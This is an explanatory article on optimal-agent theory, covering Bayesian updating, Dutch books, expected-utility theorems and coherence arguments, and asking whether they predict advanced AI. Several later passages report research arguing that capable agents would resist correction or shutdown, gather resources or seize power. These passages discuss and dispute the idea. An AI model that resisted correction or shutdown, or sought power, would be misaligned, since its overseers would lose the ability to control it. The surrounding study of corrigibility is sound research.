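# Optimal-agent theory and advanced AI: do Bayesian rationality and related properties help predict or control it?

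## What is an optimal agent, and what could theorems about one tell us about AI?

Optimal-agent theory is the mathematical study of how an ideally rational decision-maker would form beliefs and choose actions. It developed in philosophy, statistics and economics, and for most of its history the decision-maker was a person. Since about 2000, some AI researchers have applied it to machines. They reason that a very capable AI system may share certain properties with the ideal, however it was built, and that knowing those properties would help people predict the system's behaviour or keep control of it.

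Nobody designs today's leading AI systems to be ideally rational. Engineers train a language model, a program that predicts the next fragment of a text, on an enormous amount of human writing, then train it further with rewards for good answers and finished tasks. The resulting system has limited computing power and often contradicts itself. Whether a theorem about perfect reasoners applies to such a system depends on the theorem's assumptions, which take a few definitions to explain.

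### Agents, environments and policies

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever produces those observations and is affected by those actions. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, for choosing its next action based on everything it has observed and done so far.

These definitions are deliberately minimal. A thermostat counts as an agent because it observes a temperature and switches a heater on or off. A language model with a web browser also counts, since it observes the pages it loads and acts by clicking and writing. A policy need not involve anything like deliberation, and could be a printed table that lists an action for every possible history. An optimal agent is one whose policy scores at least as high as any other on some measure of success, so the term means little without specifying the measure and the environments in which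 it applies.

### Beliefs: two urns

Agents seldom observe everything that matters to them, so a Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about its environment. The probability before seeing a piece of evidence is the hypothesis's prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

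Suppose two urns look the same from outside. In the first, 80% of the balls are red; in the second, 40% are. Someone tosses a coin to pick an urn, so the prior for each is 1/2, and the agent draws one ball from it. If the ball is red, the agent multiplies each urn's prior by its share of red balls, which gives 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the first urn and 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the second. The posteriors have to add up to 1, so the agent divides each number by their sum, 0.6, and gets 2/3 and 1/3. If the ball is any other colour, the same steps give 0.1 and 0.3 before dividing, and the probability of the first urn falls to 1/4.

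Now consider the agent just before the draw. It expects a red ball with probability 0.6 and another colour with probability 0.4, so the average of its possible posteriors for the first urn is

0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.4 + 0.1 = 1/2,

which is exactly its prior. This is the martingale property: a Bayesian's expected posterior equals its prior, so nobody can predict the direction of its next change of mind from its present belief. The intuition is simple enough. An agent that expected to be more confident tomorrow, on average, would already have grounds to be more confident today.

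The average here uses the agent's own probabilities. An onlooker who knows that the first urn is on the table expects red with probability 0.8, and so expects the agent's posterior to average about 0.58. A belief that climbs steadily in one case therefore does not prove that the agent reasoned badly. Faulty reasoning shows only over many cases, if the climb was predictable from what the agent already believed.

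Bayes' rule also doesn't specify which prior an agent should start with. If an agent's prior for the first urn is 1/10, the same red ball raises it to 2/11, or about 18%. This agent has followed the rule as faithfully as the one at 2/3. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a long-standing disagreement about it. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that is coherent, meaning that it obeys the axioms of probability. Objective Bayesians also require it to be free of bias, which roughly means spreading belief evenly unless there is a reason not to.

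### From a belief to a choice

To choose an action, the agent needs a utility function as well as beliefs. This function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Decision theorists today mostly treat these numbers as measuring preference, not amounts of pleasure or money, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

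The agent can buy a ticket for 6 dollars that pays 10 dollars if the urn is the first one. Its utility is the number of dollars it gains. Before the draw, its expected gain from buying is 1/2 × 10 − 6 = −1 dollar, so it declines. If the ball is red, the expected gain is 2/3 × 10 − 6, or about 67 cents, so it buys. If the ball is any other colour, the expected gain is −3.50 dollars, so it declines.

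A poorer agent might choose differently. Say that it owns 6 dollars in all and that its utility is the square root of its wealth, so that each further dollar matters less than the one before. After a red ball it too believes in the first urn with probability 2/3. Keeping its money has a utility of √6, about 2.45. Buying the ticket has an expected utility of 2/3 × √10 + 1/3 × 0, about 2.11, so it declines. Both agents prefer more money to less, and they hold the same belief. (Daniel Bernoulli made the same point in 1738 with a lottery ticket that a rich man would be sensible to buy and a pauper would not.)

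The bet also illustrates regret, the gap between how well an agent does and how well the best possible policy would do. For the agent that counts dollars, the best policy is to buy only after a red ball, which earns 0.6 × 2/3 = $0.40 on average. Never buying earns nothing, so its regret is $0.40. Always buying loses $1 on average, so its regret is $1.40. The best policy here sees the same ball as the agent and can't look inside the urn.

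Researchers measure regret in slightly different ways, which affects how much their theorems assume. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a proportional, worst-case measure. For every goal in a given family, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must have at least 90% of the highest achievable probability of reaching it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that average regret over the family be low, which is a weaker assumption and closer to how people test AI systems.

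### Normative, constructive and necessary results

Theorems about ideal agents come in three kinds, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A normative result shows that an agent that breaks some rule does worse by its own standards. For instance, an agent that gives the first urn a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.5 would pay up to 12 dollars for a pair of tickets that together return exactly 10. This is a reason to have probabilities that add up to 1, but not evidence that any particular agent has them. Expected utility theory, for example, mispredicts people's choices in many real situations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that leaves open whether people ought to choose as the theory recommends.

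A constructive result shows that an optimal agent *can* be built in a certain way. For example, an agent bets optimally if it keeps a posterior over the urns and uses it to choose the option with the higher expected utility. But an agent that follows the policy "buy after red", which contains no probabilities, also bets optimally. Nayebi observes that the classical theorems about acting on incomplete observations are constructive in this sense. They show that an agent can behave optimally by using a Bayesian belief about the hidden state of the environment, but not that it must use one.

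A necessary result shows that any agent that performs well enough must have the property. The urn example can be adapted to give one. Suppose the seller names a new price each round, anywhere from 0 to 10 dollars, and the agent has no regret, measured in dollars, at any price. After a red ball, it must buy at every price below 6.67 and refuse at every price above. After another colour, it must switch at 2.50. An observer can divide these switching prices by ten to recover the two posteriors, 2/3 and 1/4. The agent may still be only a printed table, but the table now contains the Bayesian answer. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey written to recruit mathematicians, describes a theorem that relies on essentially this method, with a choice between two medical treatments in place of the ticket.

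The toy case shows two limits of such theorems. First, the agent had to carry a posterior only because it faced a wide range of prices; the single price of 6 dollars did not require one. Nayebi states this limit generally: no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states its tasks never test. Second, the agent "contains" the information only in the sense that it can be recovered from the policy, and the system may store it in any form.

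Only necessary results bear directly on systems that nobody designed to be rational. A constructive result applies only if somebody follows its recipe. A normative result implies something about an actual system only if we already know that the system avoids the mistake the result describes. A necessary result starts from performance, which people can measure from outside and which training rewards. Richens and colleagues, for example, prove that an agent able to achieve many multi-step goals must have learned a world model, meaning information from which one can predict the effects of actions on the environment. They emphasize that they assume only competence and impose no axioms of rationality, which they note current agents do not satisfy. The theorem applies only to agents that are actually competent across its whole family of tasks, and whether a given AI system meets this condition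 is an empirical question.

Normative results can also tell us about AI if we add a claim about selection. An agent with circular preferences will pay to trade around the circle and end up poorer than it began. Levine suggests that competition may therefore favour agents that look like utility maximisers, even if no one built them that way. That may well be true, but it is a claim about markets and training methods, and it needs its own evidence.

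### Forecasting, inference and design

One hope is to use such theorems to forecast behaviour, but a forecaster would need to know an agent's prior and utility function as well as that it is rational. Of the three agents that have just seen a red ball (the one that counts dollars, the one that has only 6 dollars, and a dollar-counter whose prior was 1/10), the first buys the ticket and the others refuse, though all three are Bayesians maximising expected utility. Even without knowing the prior or utility function, a forecaster can use the theory to link an agent's choices. For example, any of the three that would buy the ticket at 6 dollars would also buy it at 5. More ambitiously, some researchers look for behaviour that nearly every utility function would favour, such as acquiring resources.

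Theorems about optimal agents can also be used to infer what is inside a system. Richens and colleagues prove one that recovers an agent's world model from its policy and goal. They compare this with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Levine notes that a policy alone is not enough to identify the goal and world model, even in principle, because many pairings of the two produce the same behaviour. In the urn example, an agent that refuses the ticket after a red ball may doubt that the urn is the first one, or may be unable to afford the loss.

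The remaining use is in designing AI, particularly correctable ("corrigible") AI, which lets people change its goals or switch it off. Constructive and normative results are especially useful here because the designer chooses what kind of agent to build. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that agents have a default incentive to preserve their current preferences, and therefore to resist correction. They call for agents that reason as if they are incomplete and possibly flawed. One of their test problems is to specify preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, but give it no incentive to cause or prevent the press.

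Designers can also apply decision theory without changing the trained model. *Position* (2026), a paper on software that coordinates language models and tools, places Bayesian decision theory in the coordinating layer. This layer treats the models' outputs as evidence and calls another tool or consults an expert only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. In the urn game, seeing the ball before deciding is worth 40 cents to the agent that counts dollars, so such a controller would pay 30 cents to see it but not 50.

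### How the programme developed

The probabilistic half of the theory goes back to Thomas Bayes, whose essay appeared in 1763, and Pierre-Simon Laplace, who first worked it out systematically. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently developed its modern form in the 1920s and 1930s. Both treated probabilities as degrees of belief and tied them to the bets a person would accept. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences which satisfy a few axioms are equivalent to maximising the expectation of some utility function. In 1954 Leonard Savage combined the two approaches by deriving both beliefs and utilities from preferences. Marcus Hutter applied the theory to AI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), which defined AIXI, an agent with unlimited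 computation that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and maximises expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". More recently, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extended AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions.

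In the 2010s the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, built a safety agenda, written by Soares and Fallenstein, around ideal agents. They defended this choice by analogy with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through the full tree of moves. The tree is far too big for a program to search, but his description gave later programmers the concepts to say what their shortcuts were approximating. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) records that the institute retitled the agenda "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second one, and researchers now use the phrase for the whole field. Within it, Alex Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* distinguishes work on what an ideal agent should do, attempts to characterise which systems are agents at all, and the search for agents that are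 safe or limited in principle.

The turn towards proving which properties agents must have dates fairly clearly from September 2021. In *Selection Theorems*, John Wentworth called for theorems about which kinds of agent natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition will favour across a broad class of environments. He counted the classical arguments for expected utility as early examples, but conceded that neither their assumptions nor the agents they describe quite fit the real world. The newer selection theorems are narrower. Each is a proof that any agent performing well enough on certain tasks must have a given property. Nayebi explicitly presents the 2026 theorems as selection arguments of Wentworth's kind.

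## Why would an ideal agent follow Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility?

The classical arguments that Wentworth counted as early selection theorems are decades older than the AI research, and their inventors had gamblers, consumers and statisticians in mind. Most of the arguments show that an agent that breaks some rule of belief or choice will, in some situation, do worse by its own standards than it could have done. How much this proves depends on the situation, especially what the agent knows in advance and whether it can opt out.

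### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to another, when exactly one of them must happen. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of language models. The agent values a ticket that pays $1 on the first outcome at 60 cents, and a similar ticket on the second at 50 cents. If it buys both for $1.10, it loses ten cents whichever outcome occurs, because exactly one ticket pays $1. If its probabilities had added up to 0.9, a bookmaker could have bought both tickets from it for 90 cents and collected the dollar.

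The Dutch book theorem generalises the example to the three axioms of probability. No probability is negative, a certain truth has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. If the prices an agent regards as fair break any of these axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Ramsey and credits Lehman and Kemeny with independently proving the converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument needs the converse because, if agents that obeyed the axioms could lose just as surely, the threat of loss would be no reason to obey them.

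An obvious reply is that the agent can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The philosopher Alan Hájek has also pointed out that an agent that thinks $1.10 is a fair price for the pair of tickets should be as willing to sell the pair as to buy it, and selling it makes a certain ten cents. So the probabilities that expose the agent to a sure loss also allow it a sure gain. Hájek repairs the argument by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Agents that obey the axioms can then make sure gains too, and only agents that break them face sure losses.

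Ramsey and de Finetti understood the fault as a kind of inconsistency, and the lost money as a sign of it. The pair of tickets is certain to pay a dollar, so an agent that values it at $1.10 has put two prices on the same thing, whether or not anybody exploits it. But avoiding every such inconsistency requires a lot of logical ability. An agent that gives probability 0.5 to a difficult mathematical statement that is in fact provable also breaks the axioms, at least in their stronger versions. Yet 0.5 may be a sensible probability if the agent hasn't found the proof.

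### A Dutch book over time

Bets placed all at once constrain only what an agent believes at that moment. The agent could obey the axioms today and tomorrow but change its beliefs in between by any rule. The usual argument for updating by Bayes' rule therefore uses bets placed at different times. Lewis (1999), in *Why conditionalize?*, recalls writing the argument as a course handout in 1972. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with full credit to Lewis.

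The two urns can illustrate it. The agent gives each urn a probability of 1/2 and expects a red ball with probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule a red ball should take it to 2/3 for the first urn, but this agent has a settled habit of ignoring red balls and will stay at 1/2. Before the draw, a bookmaker who knows the habit sells it three tickets:

- for $12, a ticket that pays $30 if the ball is red and the urn is the first one;
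- for $8, a ticket that pays $20 if the ball is not red;
- for $3, a ticket that pays $5 if the ball is red.

Each price is fair by the agent's own probabilities, and the prices total $23. If the ball is not red, the agent collects $20 and loses $3 overall. If the ball is red, the agent collects $5, and its $30 ticket now depends only on whether the urn is the first one. The agent gives this a probability of 1/2, so it sells the ticket back for $15. That brings its total to $20, and it again loses $3.

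The first two tickets together amount to a $20 bet on the first urn, refunded if the ball is not red. If the ball is red, the agent sells the same bet back for $15, so the bookmaker makes $5. The third ticket spreads that profit so that the bookmaker gains whether or not the ball is red.

This scheme works only because the bookmaker knew before the draw which way the agent would err. Against an agent that overreacts to red balls, he must take the opposite side of every bet. If he sells the same three tickets to an agent that jumps to 0.8, buying back the first one costs him $24 and leaves him with a $6 loss, while not buying it back leaves him with a gamble. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, following Bas van Fraassen, the argument assumes that the agent has fixed its rule in advance and will stick to it. A side bet can sometimes cover the risk that it won't, but only if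 the agent assigns a definite probability to its own departure from Bayes' rule. So the argument is a reason not to adopt a different updating rule, but it doesn't apply to an agent that changes its mind without following any rule.

The argument also assumes that the agent knows beforehand a list of things it might learn, exactly one of which will turn out true. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes, and the agent will learn either "it is in box 1 or 2" or "it is in box 2 or 3". If the agent conditions on whichever statement it hears, its probability for box 2 will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 either way. A bookmaker can then buy a ticket on box 2 from the agent today and sell it back tomorrow at the higher price. Dmitri Gallow, who drew attention to cases of this kind, argues that Dutch book arguments for updating by Bayes' rule are invalid. A defender can answer that the agent should have conditioned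 on the fact that it heard that statement, because it could hear only one of the two. But then the argument supports Bayes' rule only for agents that can describe their possible evidence this carefully.

The method may also justify principles that are wrong. In 1984 van Fraassen used it to defend Reflection, which says that if you suppose you will later give a claim a probability of 0.9, your probability for it on that supposition must already be 0.9. But if you have swallowed a drug that will convince you in an hour that you can fly, you should not conclude that you can probably fly, even though a bookmaker can then offer you bets that guarantee a loss. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* considers whether such counterexamples should lead us to reject every argument of this form, and criticises a test that Rachael Briggs devised to separate the good ones from the bad. According to *Reflecting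 on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), this tendency to justify too much is partly why the versions with bets placed at different times are especially controversial.

### The argument from accuracy

Some philosophers prefer an argument that doesn't rely on betting. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) prove that, under certain conditions, an agent should expect its beliefs to be most accurate if it plans to update them by Bayes' rule.

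The proof needs a measure of accuracy. One common choice, the Brier score, penalises a belief by the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. After a red ball, the agent's prior gives the first urn 2/3, so the expected penalty for adopting a new probability *x* is

2/3 × (1 − *x*)² + 1/3 × *x*².

The expected penalty is smallest at *x* = 2/3, where it is about 0.22, compared with 0.25 for staying at 1/2 and about 0.28 for jumping to 0.9. The same reasoning applies to every possible observation, so the best plan is to follow Bayes' rule whatever the agent observes. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) gives a parallel proof for practical decisions. For each possible observation, an agent that uses the posterior chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Adding up over the observations shows that no other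 way of updating has a higher expected utility beforehand.

The result depends on the measure. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, the expected penalty after a red ball would be 2/3 − *x*/3, and the agent would do best to declare itself certain. Greaves and Wallace's theorem therefore requires a "strictly proper" measure, meaning one by which an agent with any set of probabilities expects them to be more accurate than any alternative. The theorem also relies on the assumption of a known list of possible evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a challenge to another premise, that agents should maximise expected accuracy. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow replaced this premise with a theory that lets agents give extra weight to bad outcomes, and derived a different updating plan.

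Briggs and Richard Pettigrew later found an argument that doesn't rely on expectations. They add the accuracy of an agent's prior to the accuracy of its updated beliefs. If the agent plans to depart from Bayes' rule, some other prior and plan would have had a higher total in every possible state. Like the Dutch book argument, this shows that the prior and the plan don't fit together, and the agent could fix this by changing either one.

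### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Rules for belief don't settle how to choose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with an agent's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with known probabilities, and imposed four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
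- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- Independence: if it prefers L to M, it still does after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if, for some utility function, it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Levine notes that this function is unique except for its scale and zero point, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

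To construct the utility function, we assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, every other outcome is as good as some lottery between those two, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, the agent can replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent lottery, which leaves a single overall chance of the best outcome. That chance is the complicated lottery's expected utility, so the agent prefers lotteries where it is higher.

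An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to choose between uncertain options. A walker most prefers being dry without an umbrella, then being dry with one, then being wet, and the chance of rain is 0.6. If the walker's utilities for these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. A second walker with utilities of 8, 4 and 2 ranks the outcomes the same way, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The second walker would accept a higher risk of getting wet to have their hands free.

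### Money pumps

The theorem is an equivalence, so it gives no reason to accept the axioms. The best-known defence of them is the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a man offered a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, and he prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays so much more. A dean lets him switch from full to assistant professor, then to associate, then back to full, charging him $20 each time. He ends up with his original offer and is $60 poorer.

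However, the man can avoid this loss if he knows which trades are coming. He foresees that accepting the second trade will lead him to accept the third, which would leave him with the original offer and $60 poorer. So he pays for the first trade, refuses the second and ends up as an assistant professor, which he prefers to the original offer.

The book repairs the argument by putting the payment first. The dean now begins by offering to make the full professorship final for $20. If the man refuses, the dean will offer him the associate post for nothing, and if he refuses that, the assistant post. If he refuses all three offers, he keeps the full professorship for free. The man reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take the assistant post over the full professorship. Knowing this, he would take the associate post at the offer before. So he is now choosing between the associate post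 and the full professorship less $20. If he values the full professorship even slightly more than $20 above the associate post, his foresight leads him to pay for a post he already had.

He could still save his money by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. The argument rules this out by assuming that only the options still open should guide a choice, an assumption the book defends at length. It finds convincing money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. (The case for completeness is at the centre of the dispute over applying these theorems to AI.)

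### Allais's choices and the independence axiom

Independence is the axiom that thoughtful people most readily break. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised two pairs of gambles to show this. In a common dollar version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
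| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D over C, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and D's prize is much larger. No utility function fits both choices. Preferring A to B implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing), and preferring D to C implies the reverse.

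In the table, A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is the same as C and B is the same as D. Independence requires the agent to ignore the part that both options share, so anyone who picks A over B must also pick C over D. Savage admitted that he had made the popular choices himself, but after laying the gambles out by ticket, he decided that preferring D to C had been a mistake.

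Not everyone agrees that the popular choices are irrational. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory permits them because it allows a rational agent to care about the overall spread of a gamble, including how bad its worst case is. Another defence is to redescribe the outcomes. Drawing ticket 1 under gamble B means getting nothing after turning down a certain million, which may well feel worse than getting nothing under D. If these are different outcomes, the choices break no axiom. *Money-Pump Arguments* warns that this defence needs limits, because with fine enough distinctions between outcomes, any sequence of choices would be rational.

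### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent already knows the probabilities, but Savage's 1954 theorem derives them from the agent's preferences between acts. An act yields an outcome in each possible state of the world. For example, leaving an umbrella at home yields a soaking if it rains and a pleasant walk if it doesn't. If the preferences satisfy seven postulates, there is exactly one set of probabilities over states, and a utility function unique up to scale and zero point, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

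We can infer the agent's probabilities from its bets. If it prefers a prize that depends on rain to the same prize for heads on a fair coin, it thinks rain is more likely than heads. Comparing rain with finer and finer chances determines the exact probability it gives to rain. Under the sure-thing principle, the postulate that corresponds to independence, a state in which two acts have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them.

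These results require the agent to have preferences about an enormous range of acts, including impossible ones, such as an act that keeps the walker dry without an umbrella even when it rains. There must also be enough states to split any event into pieces as improbable as one likes. The probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. If money matters more to the agent when it rains, its bets on rain will depend on both how likely it thinks rain is and how much it would want the money then.

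Savage also assumed that the probabilities of states don't depend on what the agent does. Robert Nozick's 1969 discussion of the Newcomb problem showed why this matters. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. If the agent treats its choice as evidence about the prediction, taking one box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has one of $101,000. Savage's formula uses the same probability that the closed box is full whatever the agent chooses, so taking both is worth $1,000 more. Decision theorists have defended each calculation, so an agent can accept the instruction to maximise expected utility and still not know whether to take one box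 or both.

### Wald's complete class theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald derived Bayesian behaviour without assuming that the agent has beliefs. He compared decision rules, which map each possible observation to an action, by how well they do on average in each state of the world. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

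In the urn game, a $6 ticket pays $10 if the urn is the first one, and the agent sees one ball before deciding. There are four simple rules, with these average gains:

| Rule | If it is the first urn | If it is the second urn | Best for a prior on the first urn of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | $0 | $0 | up to 3/7 |
| Buy after red | $3.20 | −$2.40 | 3/7 to 9/11 |
| Always buy | $4.00 | −$6.00 | 9/11 or more |
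| Buy after another colour | $0.80 | −$3.60 | none |

The last rule does worse than "buy after red" in both urns, so it is not admissible, and no Bayesian would choose it, whatever their prior. The other three rules are admissible, and a Bayesian with the right prior would choose each of them. Wald proved that when there are finitely many states and actions, and agents may randomise, every admissible rule is the best rule for some prior. In larger problems, under further conditions, every admissible rule is either the best rule for some prior or a limit of such rules. A standard example of a limit is estimating an unknown quantity by averaging noisy measurements. No ordinary prior gives exactly that estimate, but flatter and flatter priors give estimates as close to it as one likes.

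Of the classical results, this one comes closest to a necessary result, because it starts from performance. But the standard is low enough that "always buy" passes despite ignoring the ball, since an agent nearly sure of the first urn would buy whatever the ball's colour. Behaviour also reveals the prior only loosely. If an agent buys only after red, an observer learns only that it acts as if its prior were between 3/7 and 9/11.

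### Any prior and any goal

All these theorems constrain how an agent's beliefs and choices fit together, but none of them determines its prior. An agent that starts out certain that the balls come from the second urn will still be certain after a thousand red ones, without breaking any axiom of probability. Its prior for the first urn is zero, and it stays at zero however many times Bayes' rule multiplies it. When priors differ less extremely, evidence tends to bring agents' beliefs closer together. After ten red balls in a row, drawn with replacement, an agent with a prior of 1/2 for the first urn reaches 99.9% and an agent with a prior of 1/10 reaches 99.1%.

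Evidence does not make agents' goals converge in the same way. Two agents can agree on every probability and satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, even if one wants to make money and the other wants to lose it. The man in the dean's office has to give up his circular preferences to be safe from the money pump, but he can rank the three posts in any of six orders and still satisfy the axioms.

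## Do these theorems show that advanced AI will maximise expected utility?

Some AI safety researchers use the classical arguments to predict how advanced AI will behave. They reason that an agent that breaks the axioms of expected utility will sometimes lose money for nothing, that a sufficiently advanced AI won't, and that such an AI will therefore behave like an expected-utility maximiser. Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2007. The prediction matters for safety because many of these researchers expect a powerful maximiser to gather resources and resist shutdown.

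### From wasted money to expected utility

The argument's best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about how many lives he saves. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and will save three lives, while a liver transplant costs $1 million and will save one. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he saves two fewer lives and spends $900,000 more than if he had done the reverse. He has followed a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse by the agent's own standards than another available strategy.

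To avoid every mistake of this kind, the administrator must buy as if each life had a single price (leaving aside options too large for his remaining budget). He needn't have a price in mind, and he may find the idea repugnant, because the price only describes his choices. When he does make these mistakes, he wastes money even though nobody is trying to cheat him.

Yudkowsky treats Allais's gambles in a similar way. Suppose an agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The agent will get nothing if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent will get either the certain million or the 90% gamble, depending on a switch that is currently set to the million. Before the toss, the agent is in effect choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so it pays a penny to flip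 the switch. If the coin lands tails, the agent prefers the certain million and pays another penny to flip the switch back.

Yudkowsky admits that these demonstrations are not proofs. He takes Wald's complete class theorem to be the real argument and says he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple example. He is impressed that so many different theorems lead to expected utility and that no rival theory has comparable support.

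Yudkowsky applies the theorems to AI in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an essay for Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety. He argues that an AI's programmers would rather it didn't waste money, that training favours policies that waste less, and that the AI itself may notice the waste and change its behaviour. Any of these would tend to remove a wasteful inconsistency, even if nobody involved had heard of the theorems.

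No real agent can do all the computation that perfect coherence requires. For example, an agent may give a difficult theorem a low probability, then give a higher one to the theorem and a helpful lemma together, because with the lemma it can see how to prove the theorem. This is incoherent, since the two together can't be more likely than the theorem alone. Yudkowsky therefore claims only that people won't be able to predict any large incoherence in an advanced agent, because an agent much cleverer than they are could find and fix any blunder they could foresee.

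He also lists some loopholes. Nothing would remove an inconsistency that did the agent no harm. A system might also get its power from running a fixed algorithm on an enormous amount of hardware, without going through the kind of optimisation the argument requires.

### Every policy maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that the conclusion is empty, because every policy maximises some utility function. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows how to write one down. For any history *h* and action *a*, let

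U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Consider a robot on the floor that twitches left or right once a second for three seconds, and whose policy is to twitch left, left, right. It scores 1 for each twitch and 3 in all. Each of the seven other sequences departs from the policy at least once, so it scores at most 2. The robot is a flawless utility maximiser, although nobody would say it was trying to achieve anything. (If some actions could end the sequence early, the function would also have to stay at 0 after the first departure. Otherwise the agent might gain by departing once to keep the sequence going.)

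The professor who paid the dean $60 to end up in his original post can be defended in the same way. If his utility function covers whole histories, he may have wanted to move through the three jobs in exactly that order and thought it worth $60.

Shah doesn't expect anyone to build a twitching robot, and he thinks people may well build AI systems with goals. But he objects to inferring that a system will have goals from its intelligence alone. An agent could in principle predict the world extremely well without ever using its predictions to choose an action. Whether real systems will have goals depends on who builds them and how, and the theorems contain no information about that.

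He has since added another argument. In a world without uncertainty, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. Yet an AI that wanted to seize power would be just as dangerous there as in our world. The danger must then come from which outcomes the AI ranks highly, and the axioms don't specify those.

### Which utility functions count?

Defenders of the argument mostly accept Shah's construction but say they never had such utility functions in mind. In his examples, Yudkowsky assigns utilities to things like pizzas, cities and lives, never to the exact sequence of actions that led to them.

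*A simple toy coherence theorem* shows how much this restriction changes. Suppose a robot can move from any room of a house to any other once a minute, and only its location at the end of an hour matters. Its policy is to stay where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it could go to the bedroom but stays, so the policy is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as good as the bedroom. If it starts in the bedroom, the same reasoning requires the bedroom to be at least as good as the kitchen. This applies to every pair of rooms, so the policy is optimal only if all the rooms are equally good.

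This proof doesn't require a bookmaker or trades, and it still applies if the policy is somewhat imperfect. If the policy always comes within a small margin of the best possible result, the values of the rooms can differ by no more than that margin. But the proof assumes the robot knows exactly where it is, so it doesn't hold for agents that are uncertain about the current state of the world, as real agents almost always are.

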